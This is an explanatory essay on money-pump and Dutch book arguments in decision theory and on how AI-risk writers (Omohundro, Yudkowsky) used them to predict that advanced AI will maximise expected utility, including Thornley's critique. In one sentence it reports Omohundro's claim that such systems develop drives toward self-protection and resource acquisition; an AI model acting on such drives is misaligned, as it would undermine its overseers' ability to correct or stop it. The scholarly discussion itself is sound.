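# Does exploitability matter when nobody is there to exploit it?

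## Money pumps, waste and exploitation

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose, a money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than if it had not traded, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable. Only agents with certain patterns of preference would accept all the trades. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to argue that those patterns are irrational. Since about 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Both uses start from trades that somebody could offer, but mostly nobody does. It is then far from obvious whether the preferences are still defective, or whether anything would eliminate the agents that have them.

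### Round the cycle

The standard case is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a penny, and since it prefers C to A, it pays. The trader then offers B for C and a penny, and it pays again because it prefers B to C. Finally, the trader offers A for B and a penny, and it pays because it prefers A to B. The agent now holds A again and is three pence poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and an agent with £3 would lose all of it in a hundred rounds.

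People can fall into such a cycle without being foolish. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three, but prefers three to one because those do taste different. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money pump in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate post at $5,500 and an assistant post at $6,000. The candidate goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are not, and so prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean charges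 $20 for each change of contract, so the candidate has paid $60 by the time the first offer comes back.

The story assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth a penny, which is easy to grant, since the payment can be made smaller or the stakes higher. It also assumes, more importantly, that the agent takes each offer without looking ahead. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and knows that a refusal ends the dealing. It can see that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back, so accepting the second trade would leave it with A and three pence poorer. It therefore prefers to stop at C, having paid one penny for something it likes better than A.

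Foresight does not save it from every trader, though. Gustafsson describes a different sequence, which he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. The agent again starts with A. The first offer is to pay a penny and simply keep A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C. A sophisticated agent, one that predicts its own later choices correctly, works backwards:

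1. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A.
2. At the middle offer, refusing therefore means getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B.
3. At the first offer, refusing therefore means getting B. It prefers A to B, even at the cost of a penny, so it pays.

The agent has bought back what it already owned, even though it knew which trades were coming. This money pump is much more convincing than the textbook one, because we can't explain the loss by saying that the agent failed to look ahead or that the trader knew more.

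Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. An agent might have a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. It would then regard 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. If it buys both, it spends £1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so it gets £1 back and loses 10p whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money however things turn out is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey and gives the general result that if an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955. Given some restrictions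 on which bets count, no such set exists if the prices obey the rules, as 60p and 40p would in this example.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Money-pump arguments are usually meant to show that a rational agent maximises expected utility, not just that it avoids cyclic preferences. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

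Why should anyone's preferences have this form? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered with a theorem about preferences over gambles, where a sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. In the usual modern statement it has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
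- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A.

The theorem is that if preferences satisfy all four, there is a way of assigning a number u to each outcome such that the agent likes gamble X at least as much as gamble Y exactly when

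Σ pX(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ pY(o) · u(o),

where pX(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. The agent need not calculate anything. It chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, and that is all the theorem establishes. Leonard Savage and others later proved versions in which the probabilities too come from the agent's own preferences.

This theorem involves no trader, money, loss or exploitation, and it does not imply that violating an axiom harms an agent. Writers on AI have often described it otherwise. *AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, credits the theorem with showing that any decision process that does not maximise expected utility is exploitable. That conclusion requires a separate argument for each axiom, showing that whoever violates it will accept some losing series of trades.

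For transitivity the cycle does the job, at least for violations of that shape. For independence, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, builds a pump out of a well-known pattern in people's choices, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with a coin toss in front, where heads means getting nothing. So set a switch to the $1 million option and announce the toss. Before it, such a person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up tails, the person now faces the first pair, wants the sure million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have been better however the coin fell. (A person who looks ahead would see through this one. Gustafsson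 has versions for people who do.)

Completeness is more contentious. An agent violates it by having a preferential gap, which means that it has no preference between two options, and still has none when one of them is slightly improved. The philosopher Elliott Thornley claims that such an agent need never be money-pumped.

Nobody has a money pump for continuity. Gustafsson comes closest, with an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some dreaded outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This may be strange, but each penny buys a real reduction in a risk the agent cares about, so there is no guaranteed loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that it is false, or at least unsupported, that every axiom has an exploitability argument behind it. For practical purposes the problem looks fixable, because one can assume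 continuity to keep the model simple, as Bales suggests, and rely on exploitability arguments for the other three axioms.

### Waste, exploitability and exploitation

People often use "exploitation" to cover three different claims: that an agent wastes something it values, that some possible trader could profit from the agent's preferences, and that an actual trader does profit from them.

An agent can waste a great deal without any trader being able to exploit it. In a talk in September 2007, Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. The bird lost time and energy, but no trader could have gained either. Omohundro attributes this to a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, but that seems wrong. The bird was mistaken about where a rival was, but wanting rivals out of its territory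 is a consistent preference, with no cycle for a trader to exploit.

Gustafsson has a subtler case, in which the agent does trade. Someone with cyclic preferences faces a set of choices arranged so that, whichever way they go, they pay a penny for an option they could have had free by another route. But the trader cannot predict which option they will end up with, and may have to hand over something valuable to collect the penny, so the scheme is a poor way to make money. The same person is still vulnerable to other schemes, so the case shows only that an agent can be certain to waste money on a given occasion without the trader profiting on that occasion.

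Conversely, an agent can be exploitable, in the sense that some possible money pump exists for its preferences, and never lose anything. The person with the rain credences loses nothing if no bookie comes by. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a person might also avoid clever bookies or decline to bet. They could even gain a sure 10p if a foolish bookie bought both tickets from them at the same 60p and 50p.

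The agent is exploited in the ordinary sense only when there is someone like the dean, who really takes the $60, so that it loses through such trades and someone else gains.

Much of the writing on AI blurs these claims. In his AGI-08 talk in March 2008, Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values," which is a definition of waste. It covers one of his favourite examples, an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and so keeps driving in circles. A taxi firm could keep making money from this agent, so it is exploitable. If it drives itself, it still wastes time and petrol, but nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky makes a related point in a footnote, where he responds to a reader who asks why it matters which person has the penny. He says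 the penny can stand for time lost moving pizza slices around, which nobody else gains.

Whether cyclic preferences are a problem when no trader is around depends on what is wrong with them. If the problem is that someone will take the agent's money, an agent alone on an island is safe. If the problem is waste, the agent may still be at risk, but only if its surroundings lead it round the cycle. There is usually no reason to expect surroundings to present options in the order an exploiter would choose.

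### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, brought these ideas to bear on machines. The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, announces that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) adds that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and derives drives toward self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed the reasoning from 2015 on. It has come to be known as the coherence argument, "coherent" meaning that an agent's preferences and beliefs can be represented as maximising expected utility. Laid out in steps, largely following Bales, it runs:

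1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, some possible series of trades would lead it to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI agents will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So advanced AI agents will satisfy the four axioms.
4. Any agent that satisfies the four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility.
5. So advanced AI agents will choose as if maximising expected utility.

Step 4 is the theorem, and steps 3 and 5 follow by logic. Step 1 is where continuity and completeness make difficulties.

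Step 1 concerns trades that someone might offer in some possible situation, so a philosopher can settle it with a decision tree, but Step 2 is a forecast about which machines will exist. Omohundro saw that competition alone would not support this forecast well enough. In the AGI-08 talk he grants that economic competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the faults that competitors are exploiting at the time. The bird could keep attacking bumpers because its ancestors had not met any. A self-improving AI, he argues, would instead inspect its own structure, consider every possible vulnerability, and remove the ones worth fixing. On this account, it would do so even if no trader ever turned up to exploit them.

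Yudkowsky's conclusion is more guarded. He allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He expects a sufficiently advanced machine to look roughly coherent to humans, who would not be able to catch it going in circles even if it did. This claim is about how far the machine would exceed its observers' abilities, and it could be true even if the machine still had many exploitable preferences.

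Either way, the theorem does not show that an AI will avoid violating the axioms just because violating them would make it exploitable. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to this inference early on. They observed that people violate the axioms and do fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but do not generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would be under only weak pressure to change.

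## Exploitability as evidence of inconsistent preferences

An agent that limits its losses may have little reason to change, but many philosophers would still call it irrational. In their view, a money pump or Dutch book only reveals a fault that the agent has whether or not anybody exploits it.

This view goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where the betting argument takes up a single sentence. Ramsey first derives the laws of probability from laws of consistent preference. He then writes that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which would be absurd. He adds only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against them. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, reads the Dutch book as an illustration of a situation that is already bad, and credits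 this reading to Brian Skyrms. The order of Ramsey's sentences favours this reading, though philosophers still dispute what he meant to show, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

David Lewis wrote, "There aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around," and added that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). Lewis thinks the person is irrational, whether or not they are at risk, because they have two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth.

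### One thing at two prices

The agent from earlier has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry together pay £1 whatever the weather. The agent values a pound at £1, but values the same pound at 60p + 50p = £1.10 when a bookie describes it as two tickets. In Armendt's account, every Dutch book works this way. The bookie sells the agent something at the higher of its two prices and buys it back, or its equivalent, at the lower. He calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, when both guide one's choices. He doesn't base its badness on the lost money, and thinks it would be hard to find a more basic principle that explains why it is bad. Pointing out that there are no cunning bettors therefore attacks "the drama, but not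 the situation it illustrates", because the agent still evaluates the same thing in two different ways.

This arithmetic assumes, though, that the value of each bet is independent of the others. An agent that would pay 60p for one ticket and 50p for the other need not pay £1.10 for both. After buying the rain ticket for 60p, it might notice that the two tickets together are worth exactly £1, and offer only 40p for the second. The blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* calls this the package principle objection, and describes a related case in which someone has already placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may now refuse every ticket at any price, so her prices reveal little about her beliefs. Armendt himself considers the objection to this assumption the important criticism that remains.

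Someone who prices bets as a package still has the odd credences. This suggests that the fault is in the credences rather than the prices, which is roughly Christensen's (1996) position in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. To adapt his point to weather, if one of them is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow", something is wrong with its beliefs, although it would never bet on anything. His version of the argument relies on fairness. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions as fair* a bet at 2:1, even if the agent dislikes risk and has good reason not to take it. If someone who knows nothing about the weather can work out from a set of odds alone how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that sanction them. Christensen grants that this argument isn't conclusive. The package objection can still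 be raised, because odds that are fair one at a time may not be fair together.

Lewis's diagnosis fits cyclic preferences less well than it fits betting prices. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has compared three different pairs, so it has not plainly given any one thing two values. Its preference for C over A contradicts the other two preferences only if preferring A to B and B to C commits it to preferring A to C, which the money pump was meant to establish.

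In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show the fault without a trader or a series of trades. Suppose the candidate is offered all three of the dean's contracts at once. Whichever they pick, they prefer another, so no choice satisfies them. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers out of three. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the Alps would seem cowardly. If Maurice can choose among all three, he may happily go to Rome.

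One could answer that Maurice's preferences are not really cyclic, since "home instead of the Alps" and "home instead of Rome" are different outcomes to him. Levy accepts this for Maurice. But if we could always redescribe outcomes this way, nobody could have cyclic preferences, so redescription must sometimes be illegitimate. Levy argues that even then, the agent may see a choice among three options differently from a choice between two. Gustafsson's later pumps handle this better, because foresight reduces each decision to a comparison of two things. But they again require a trader, or at least something that presents options in the order a trader would.

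### Why a possible trader is enough

As Gustafsson defines it, a money-pump argument need only describe one possible situation in which the suspect preferences lead an otherwise rational agent to buy back what it already had. The agent must know from the start which offers are coming. For cyclic preferences, the whole argument is roughly:

1. In some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences would knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free.
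2. It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.
3. If some preferences force an agent to be irrational in any possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.
4. So cyclic preferences are irrational, even in an agent that no one will ever exploit.

(He argues in the same way for completeness and independence, with further assumptions.)

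If exploitation had to be likely, rather than just possible, to show irrationality, two candidates with identical preferences could differ in rationality because only one of them worked for the corrupt dean. That candidate would then become rational when the dean retired. Gustafsson rules this out by denying that there is any "rational luck". He can therefore set aside Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think it unlikely to ever meet a trader who would exploit it. The amount lost doesn't matter to him either. One version of his money pump takes more than a million dollars, but losing a penny would be enough to show the irrationality.

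Even if every possible situation counts, ordinary preferences don't fail the test just because people who have them would do worse in some situations. A rich eccentric could reward people for having cyclic preferences, and everyone else would then do worse, but they would not have to act irrationally. Derek Parfit's point that cyclic preferences may have good effects fails against Gustafsson for the same reason.

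An endless series of offers is a harder case for Gustafsson. Each offer gives the agent more money than the last, but if it accepts them all it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. So even an agent with faultless preferences, which simply prefers more money to less, must forgo a sure gain. Gustafsson accepts this, but replies that forgoing a gain is not a sign of irrationality, whereas paying an exploiter for what one could have kept is. He adds that an agent with foresight need not pay an exploiter even here. The distinction is odd, because if the exploiter is there only to illustrate a fault, it is unclear why paying him a penny should reveal one when forgoing a penny does not.

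The pump alone isn't enough to support the third premise either. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* asks why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter. Lewis and Armendt can answer that it doesn't, since on their account the agent already has its two valuations and a bookie would only take advantage of them. Gustafsson relies on the principle that there is no rational luck. Someone who thinks rationality means doing well in the circumstances one has reason to expect will reject that principle, and no pump will persuade them to accept it.

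Inconsistent beliefs are a natural comparison for cyclic preferences. A person who believes two things that cannot both be true has made a mistake even if nobody ever asks about them. But at least one of those beliefs is already false, whereas cyclic preferences may do the agent no harm until somebody makes the right offers. The comparison therefore gives Gustafsson's view some support, but not enough to establish it.

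A bookie could also exploit some rational people over time. Reflection is the principle that an agent should adopt now the credences it expects to have later, and a bookie can exploit anyone who violates it. But as Christensen points out, people who expect to take drugs or forget things are right to distrust their later credences. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) compares such cases with cyclic preferences to question whether exploitability must be proof of irrationality. Gustafsson avoids the problem by stipulating that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the pump.

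### The preferences or the choices

In the money pump that works against agents with foresight, paying a penny to keep A is sensible, given what the agent would do if it refused. Gustafsson agrees, and says he is objecting to the structure of the agent's preferences, not to this first choice. The agent could have kept A for free by refusing every offer, but it can't rely on itself to refuse the later ones because its preferences are cyclic.

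We could instead blame the agent's habit of deciding afresh at every step. A *resolute* agent plans to refuse all the offers and sticks to the plan. It keeps both A and the penny, and its preferences are still cyclic. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how resoluteness might work and rejects them all. If the agent refuses to swap A for C at the last offer although it prefers C, all things considered, it chooses against its own preference, which he thinks is irrational. If making the plan changes what the agent prefers, it escapes by giving up the cycle, and the original preferences still look defective. An agent might also dislike getting pumped for its own sake, but once it has traded A away, it can no longer keep A for free, and he thinks it irrational to care about a sunk cost. He says the same about the first offer, because the agent can already predict that it won't keep A for free.

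These replies depend on his stated assumption that only what still lies ahead should affect a choice. Some defenders of resolute choice deny this, so they are unlikely to be moved. *Money Pump with Foresight* takes a middle position, arguing that no one can exploit a resolute chooser but that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute. The resolute agent may be a distraction if we want to know which preferences are defective, but it matters much more if we want to know which agents will lose money, because it has cyclic preferences and loses no money.

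### Changing one's mind

Lewis meant his diagnosis to cover bets made at different times as well as bets made together. But someone who values a thing differently on Monday and on Tuesday may have changed their mind. In Christensen's example, a professor is going out to dinner with the department. The professor's credence is 0.5 that the chair has booked a Thai restaurant, and 0.9 that dinner will be enjoyable if so. But if the professor learns that the restaurant is Thai, their credence that dinner will be enjoyable will become 0.8. A bookie who knows all this offers two bets now, and a third if the professor learns that the restaurant is Thai. Each bet is fair by the professor's credences when it is offered.

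| Outcome | Bet 1 (now) | Bet 2 (now) | Bet 3 (later) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai restaurant, enjoys dinner | +$10 | +$5 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Thai restaurant, doesn't enjoy it | −$90 | +$5 | +$80 | −$5 |
| Another restaurant | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that a sure loss of this kind reveals any irrationality. He holds that what someone ought to believe at a given time does not depend directly on what they believe at other times. When judging rationality, he treats a person's earlier and later selves much as he would two different people. His argument starts from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a traveller in New York, destroys the body, and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Hedden says that to know what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe, we need to know its evidence, but not whether it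 is the same person as the traveller.

If he is right, the losing bets are a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither betrayed to both doing so. In Hedden's version, the bookie adds a cent to each deal, so the earlier self expects to gain by accepting its bets, whatever the later self does, and the later self expects to gain by accepting the final one. Yet both would prefer that neither accepted. We don't usually call the prisoners irrational, so it's unclear why we should call the two selves irrational when they want the same thing and disagree only about which bets will pay.

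Christensen shows the limit of this defence. Suppose the professor already thinks that 0.8 would be the reasonable credence on learning that the restaurant is Thai. Then the bookie can offer a version of the third bet now, to be called off if they go elsewhere, and it is fair by the professor's present opinions. So is the first bet, which uses 0.9 for the same credence. These opinions are inconsistent at a single time, and Hedden's view allows us to criticise that. There is no such inconsistency if the professor's confidence will slip to 0.8 but the professor does not now think that 0.8 would be reasonable.

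Money pumps take time too, and Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also rejects arguments from how rational agents would behave over time to what they may rationally prefer. (More recently, DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, has used Hedden's view to doubt that rationality requires choices at different times to fit together.) Gustafsson answers that the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on two players with different preferences. In his pumps the agent has the same preferences throughout, and each later self knows what the earlier ones chose, so they ought to be able to coordinate. This is a good reply, because if selves who agree about everything still can't avoid paying for what they own, it is hard to see what could be at fault except their shared preferences.

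Hedden could accept that conclusion about cyclic preferences, because an agent has all of them at the same time. He would still deny that losses over time prove it. The defender of money pumps would then need an argument that doesn't involve the passage of time. Gustafsson attempts one, but it faces Levy's objection about choices among three options.

### Refusing to trade

The simplest practical objection is that an agent can refuse to bet. Lewis concedes this but thinks it is beside the point. Refusing leaves the agent's credences at 0.6 and 0.5, so any fault in them remains. Refusal is harder to explain in the case of preferences. If the agent wouldn't give up even the smallest amount to have A instead of B, we should doubt that it prefers A. If it does prefer A but turns down an exchange that it would, all things considered, rather make, Lewis will say that it is choosing irrationally,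 as he says of the resolute agent.

This answers the objection by dropping any claim that the agent will suffer. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. Armendt allows that divided-mind inconsistency may be minor, that a large enough reward could outweigh it, and that a person who has it need not be "crazy, hopelessly confused, or blameworthy".

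The coherence argument includes a forecast that advanced AI systems will not be exploitable, but this does not follow from the claim that exploitable preferences are irrational. People make arithmetic mistakes, which everyone agrees are faults, and keep making them until something corrects them. Correction through losses won't remove a fault that never causes a loss. The self-inspection that Omohundro expects might find such a fault, but the agent would also have to care enough about consistency to remove it.

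## Thornley's objection to coherence theorems

The coherence argument fails even when exploiters are present if an agent can violate one of the four axioms without being exploitable. Elliott Thornley argued that this is possible in the 2023 post "There Are No Coherence Theorems". Writers on AI safety often cited theorems as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cited, and none of them proves that claim.

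### What the cited theorems prove

Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem implies that violating its axioms harms an agent. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but their conclusion is about credences, and an agent with coherent credences could still be unable to rank two holidays.

The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. Suppose we can score how well a policy does in each possible state of the world. Roughly, according to the theorem, a policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the states if no other policy scores at least as well in every state and better in some state. This does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility. But the theorem assumes these scores, and an agent that can't rank two outcomes doesn't have a single set of scores.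 So the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, and completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms that the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

A separate money-pump argument for completeness could still fill this gap. Thornley's second claim is that the existing arguments fail, at least as predictions about AI.

### The egg and the album

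Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other. If they were exactly indifferent, adding £100 to the egg would make them prefer it, as it would with one of two identical £20 notes. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with £100, in which case they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album. A large enough sum might make them prefer the egg.

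*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who studied utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962, as calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Gustafsson thinks rationality requires completeness, but he agrees that the £100 matters. If we took an agent with orderly preferences and relabelled each case of indifference as a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit. A gap makes a practical difference only because it persists when one option is slightly improved.

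The £100 test isn't conclusive, though. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, if taste is all that matters, is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Improving one lump to three therefore doesn't break the tie with two lumps, even though the drinker can compare every pair, because the drinker's preferences aren't transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when this kind of test does reveal incompleteness, and find that it need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

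### A pump that the agent can decline

Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus £100 A-minus. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and the pump has two steps:

1. A trader offers B in exchange for A. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A-minus in exchange for B. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

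If the agent accepts both offers, it has the egg and is £100 poorer. But its preferences don't require it to accept either one. The agent with cyclic preferences paid at each step because it wanted what the trader was offering, whereas this agent could just as well keep the album. Gustafsson calls such a pump *non-forcing* and admits that it is a poor way to make money, since the trader may end up having only swapped an album for an egg.

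Yudkowsky replies to Thornley that he would swap the two goods in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and that an agent with no preference between them could hardly object. This overlooks that the agent's lack of preference gives it no reason to accept every swap, so it can still decline for some other reason.

Thornley suggests that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it takes the album, it turns down the egg, so it will then refuse the egg minus £100. It ends up with the album, which it considers no worse than what it started with. The policy only breaks ties here, because the agent doesn't prefer the egg minus £100 to the album. The resolute agent with cyclic preferences, by contrast, had to refuse something it preferred.

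Could some cleverer series of trades force the agent to choose between its policy and its preferences? Suppose that the series is finite, that the agent knows which choices are coming, and that its strict preferences contain no cycles. The proof that it can always satisfy both is short:

1. The agent lists every outcome it could reach. Because the list is finite and there are no cycles, it includes at least one outcome to which the agent prefers no other.
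2. The agent picks an outcome of this kind and makes the choices that lead there.
3. Everything it turns down on the way was on the list, so it never ends up with something worse than an option it turned down. It keeps to the policy.
4. Everything still open to it at any point was also on the list, so it never passes up something it prefers. It doesn't act against its preferences.

If results depend on chance, the agent instead lists complete plans, each with the probabilities of its possible results. The proof also assumes that the agent can carry out its plan. An agent that relies on the policy instead has to remember what it has turned down. These are real requirements, but the arrival of a trader doesn't violate any of them.

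Thornley's objection is different from the complaint that nobody will offer the trades, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises in passing in his reply to the post. An agent with cyclic preferences stays solvent only if it never meets the right trader, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences and Thornley's policy could deal with that trader every day and lose nothing.

### Gustafsson's stronger pump

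Gustafsson has a better money pump for completeness, which is meant to force the loss. The agent owns the egg and knows that up to four offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the dealing. With small fees in place of his symbols, they are:

| Offer | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| First | It keeps the egg and pays £1 |
| Second | It keeps the egg and pays £2 |
| Third | It swaps the egg for the album |
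| Fourth | It swaps the egg for the album and pays £1 |

If it refuses all four, it keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson assumes a principle of precaution, on which it is irrational to take a path that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. The agent reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer it has no preference between the egg and the album minus £1, so it might choose either.
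2. At the third, refusing might therefore leave it with the album minus £1. That is worse than the album, and refusing can't get it anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the album.
3. At the second, it is really choosing between the egg minus £2 and the album. It might choose either.
4. At the first, refusing might leave it with the egg minus £2. That is worse than the egg minus £1, and refusing can't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus £1. So it pays £1 for an egg it already owned.

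This reasoning fails under Thornley's policy. At the fourth offer, the agent has already turned down the album, so it won't accept the album minus £1. At the second offer, it has already turned down the egg minus £1, so it won't accept the egg minus £2. An agent that knows this about itself can safely refuse the first offer, because it will end up with either the egg or the album and pay nothing.

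Gustafsson objects that the policy makes the agent care about sunk costs, an objection he also makes to resolute agents. At the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album without a fee, and looking ahead, it has no preference between its two options. He applies the principle of precaution even to an agent that is certain how it will break the tie.

Thornley answers that this may be a good objection to a claim about rationality, but the coherence argument makes a prediction about what advanced AI agents will do. This seems right. If an agent is certain that it won't accept the album minus £1, it has no reason to pay for protection against accepting it. Someone could call its tie-breaking irrational, but it hasn't lost any money. Thornley concedes that the agent needs some way of sticking to a plan. If it works backwards from each choice and ignores the options it has turned down,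 it escapes the two-step pump but not all the others.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, still cite the argument against theories on which thin or ambiguous evidence leaves an agent's preferences incomplete. They then offer a new money pump for agents that care about ambiguity but have complete preferences, because the pump for incomplete preferences wouldn't work on such agents.

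Preferential gaps can also cause problems unrelated to trades. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, the independence axiom conflicts with the following principle: if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some possible prize in the first to some possible prize in the second. If such an agent keeps the other three axioms, it will therefore sometimes prefer one gamble to another without preferring any prize in the first to any prize in the second, which looks odd. That may be a reason to doubt that its preferences are rational, but it doesn't show that the agent will lose anything.

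### Shah's theorem

In his reply, Shah gives a small theorem of his own that generalizes the textbook money pump. If an agent has cyclic strict preferences and will give up a little to get what it prefers, some series of trades will leave it with less than it had. This counts as a coherence theorem if the term covers any theorem that bears on whether agents are coherent, which is what some of Thornley's critics said they had meant.

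Thornley can accept Shah's theorem because it doesn't rule out his agent, the owner of the egg, who has no cycle of strict preferences. The theorem rules out only cycles, and an argument for expected utility maximisation would have to rule out preferential gaps as well.

Thornley and Shah end up agreeing about the mathematics. Both accept that the complete class theorem implies that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must be representable as an expected utility maximiser or else risk dominated strategies. On this view, the writers Thornley criticised had left out the condition that the preferences be complete and transitive. Shah thinks the omission is benign, but Thornley disagrees because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to show.

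Thornley has the stronger argument here, and it also weakens Gustafsson's money-pump argument for full transitivity, which relies on completeness at one step. The omission would be harmless if there were another reason to expect advanced AI to rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley allows that there may be one, and that AI systems trained in the standard way may turn out to be expected utility maximisers. But then the case for expecting this would rest on that other reason rather than on the threat of exploitation.

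### Trades that the agent doesn't expect

The proof that the policy works assumes that the agent knows which choices are coming, and real agents often don't. This doesn't matter in the simplest case, where the agent's strict preferences are transitive and every offer is a swap that it can decline, keeping what it holds. The policy could stop the agent from accepting something it prefers only if the new item were better than what it holds but worse than something it had turned down. By transitivity, what it holds would then also be worse than the thing it had turned down, and the policy has already prevented that. So even if every offer comes as a surprise, a trader can't leave the agent with something worse than it once had.

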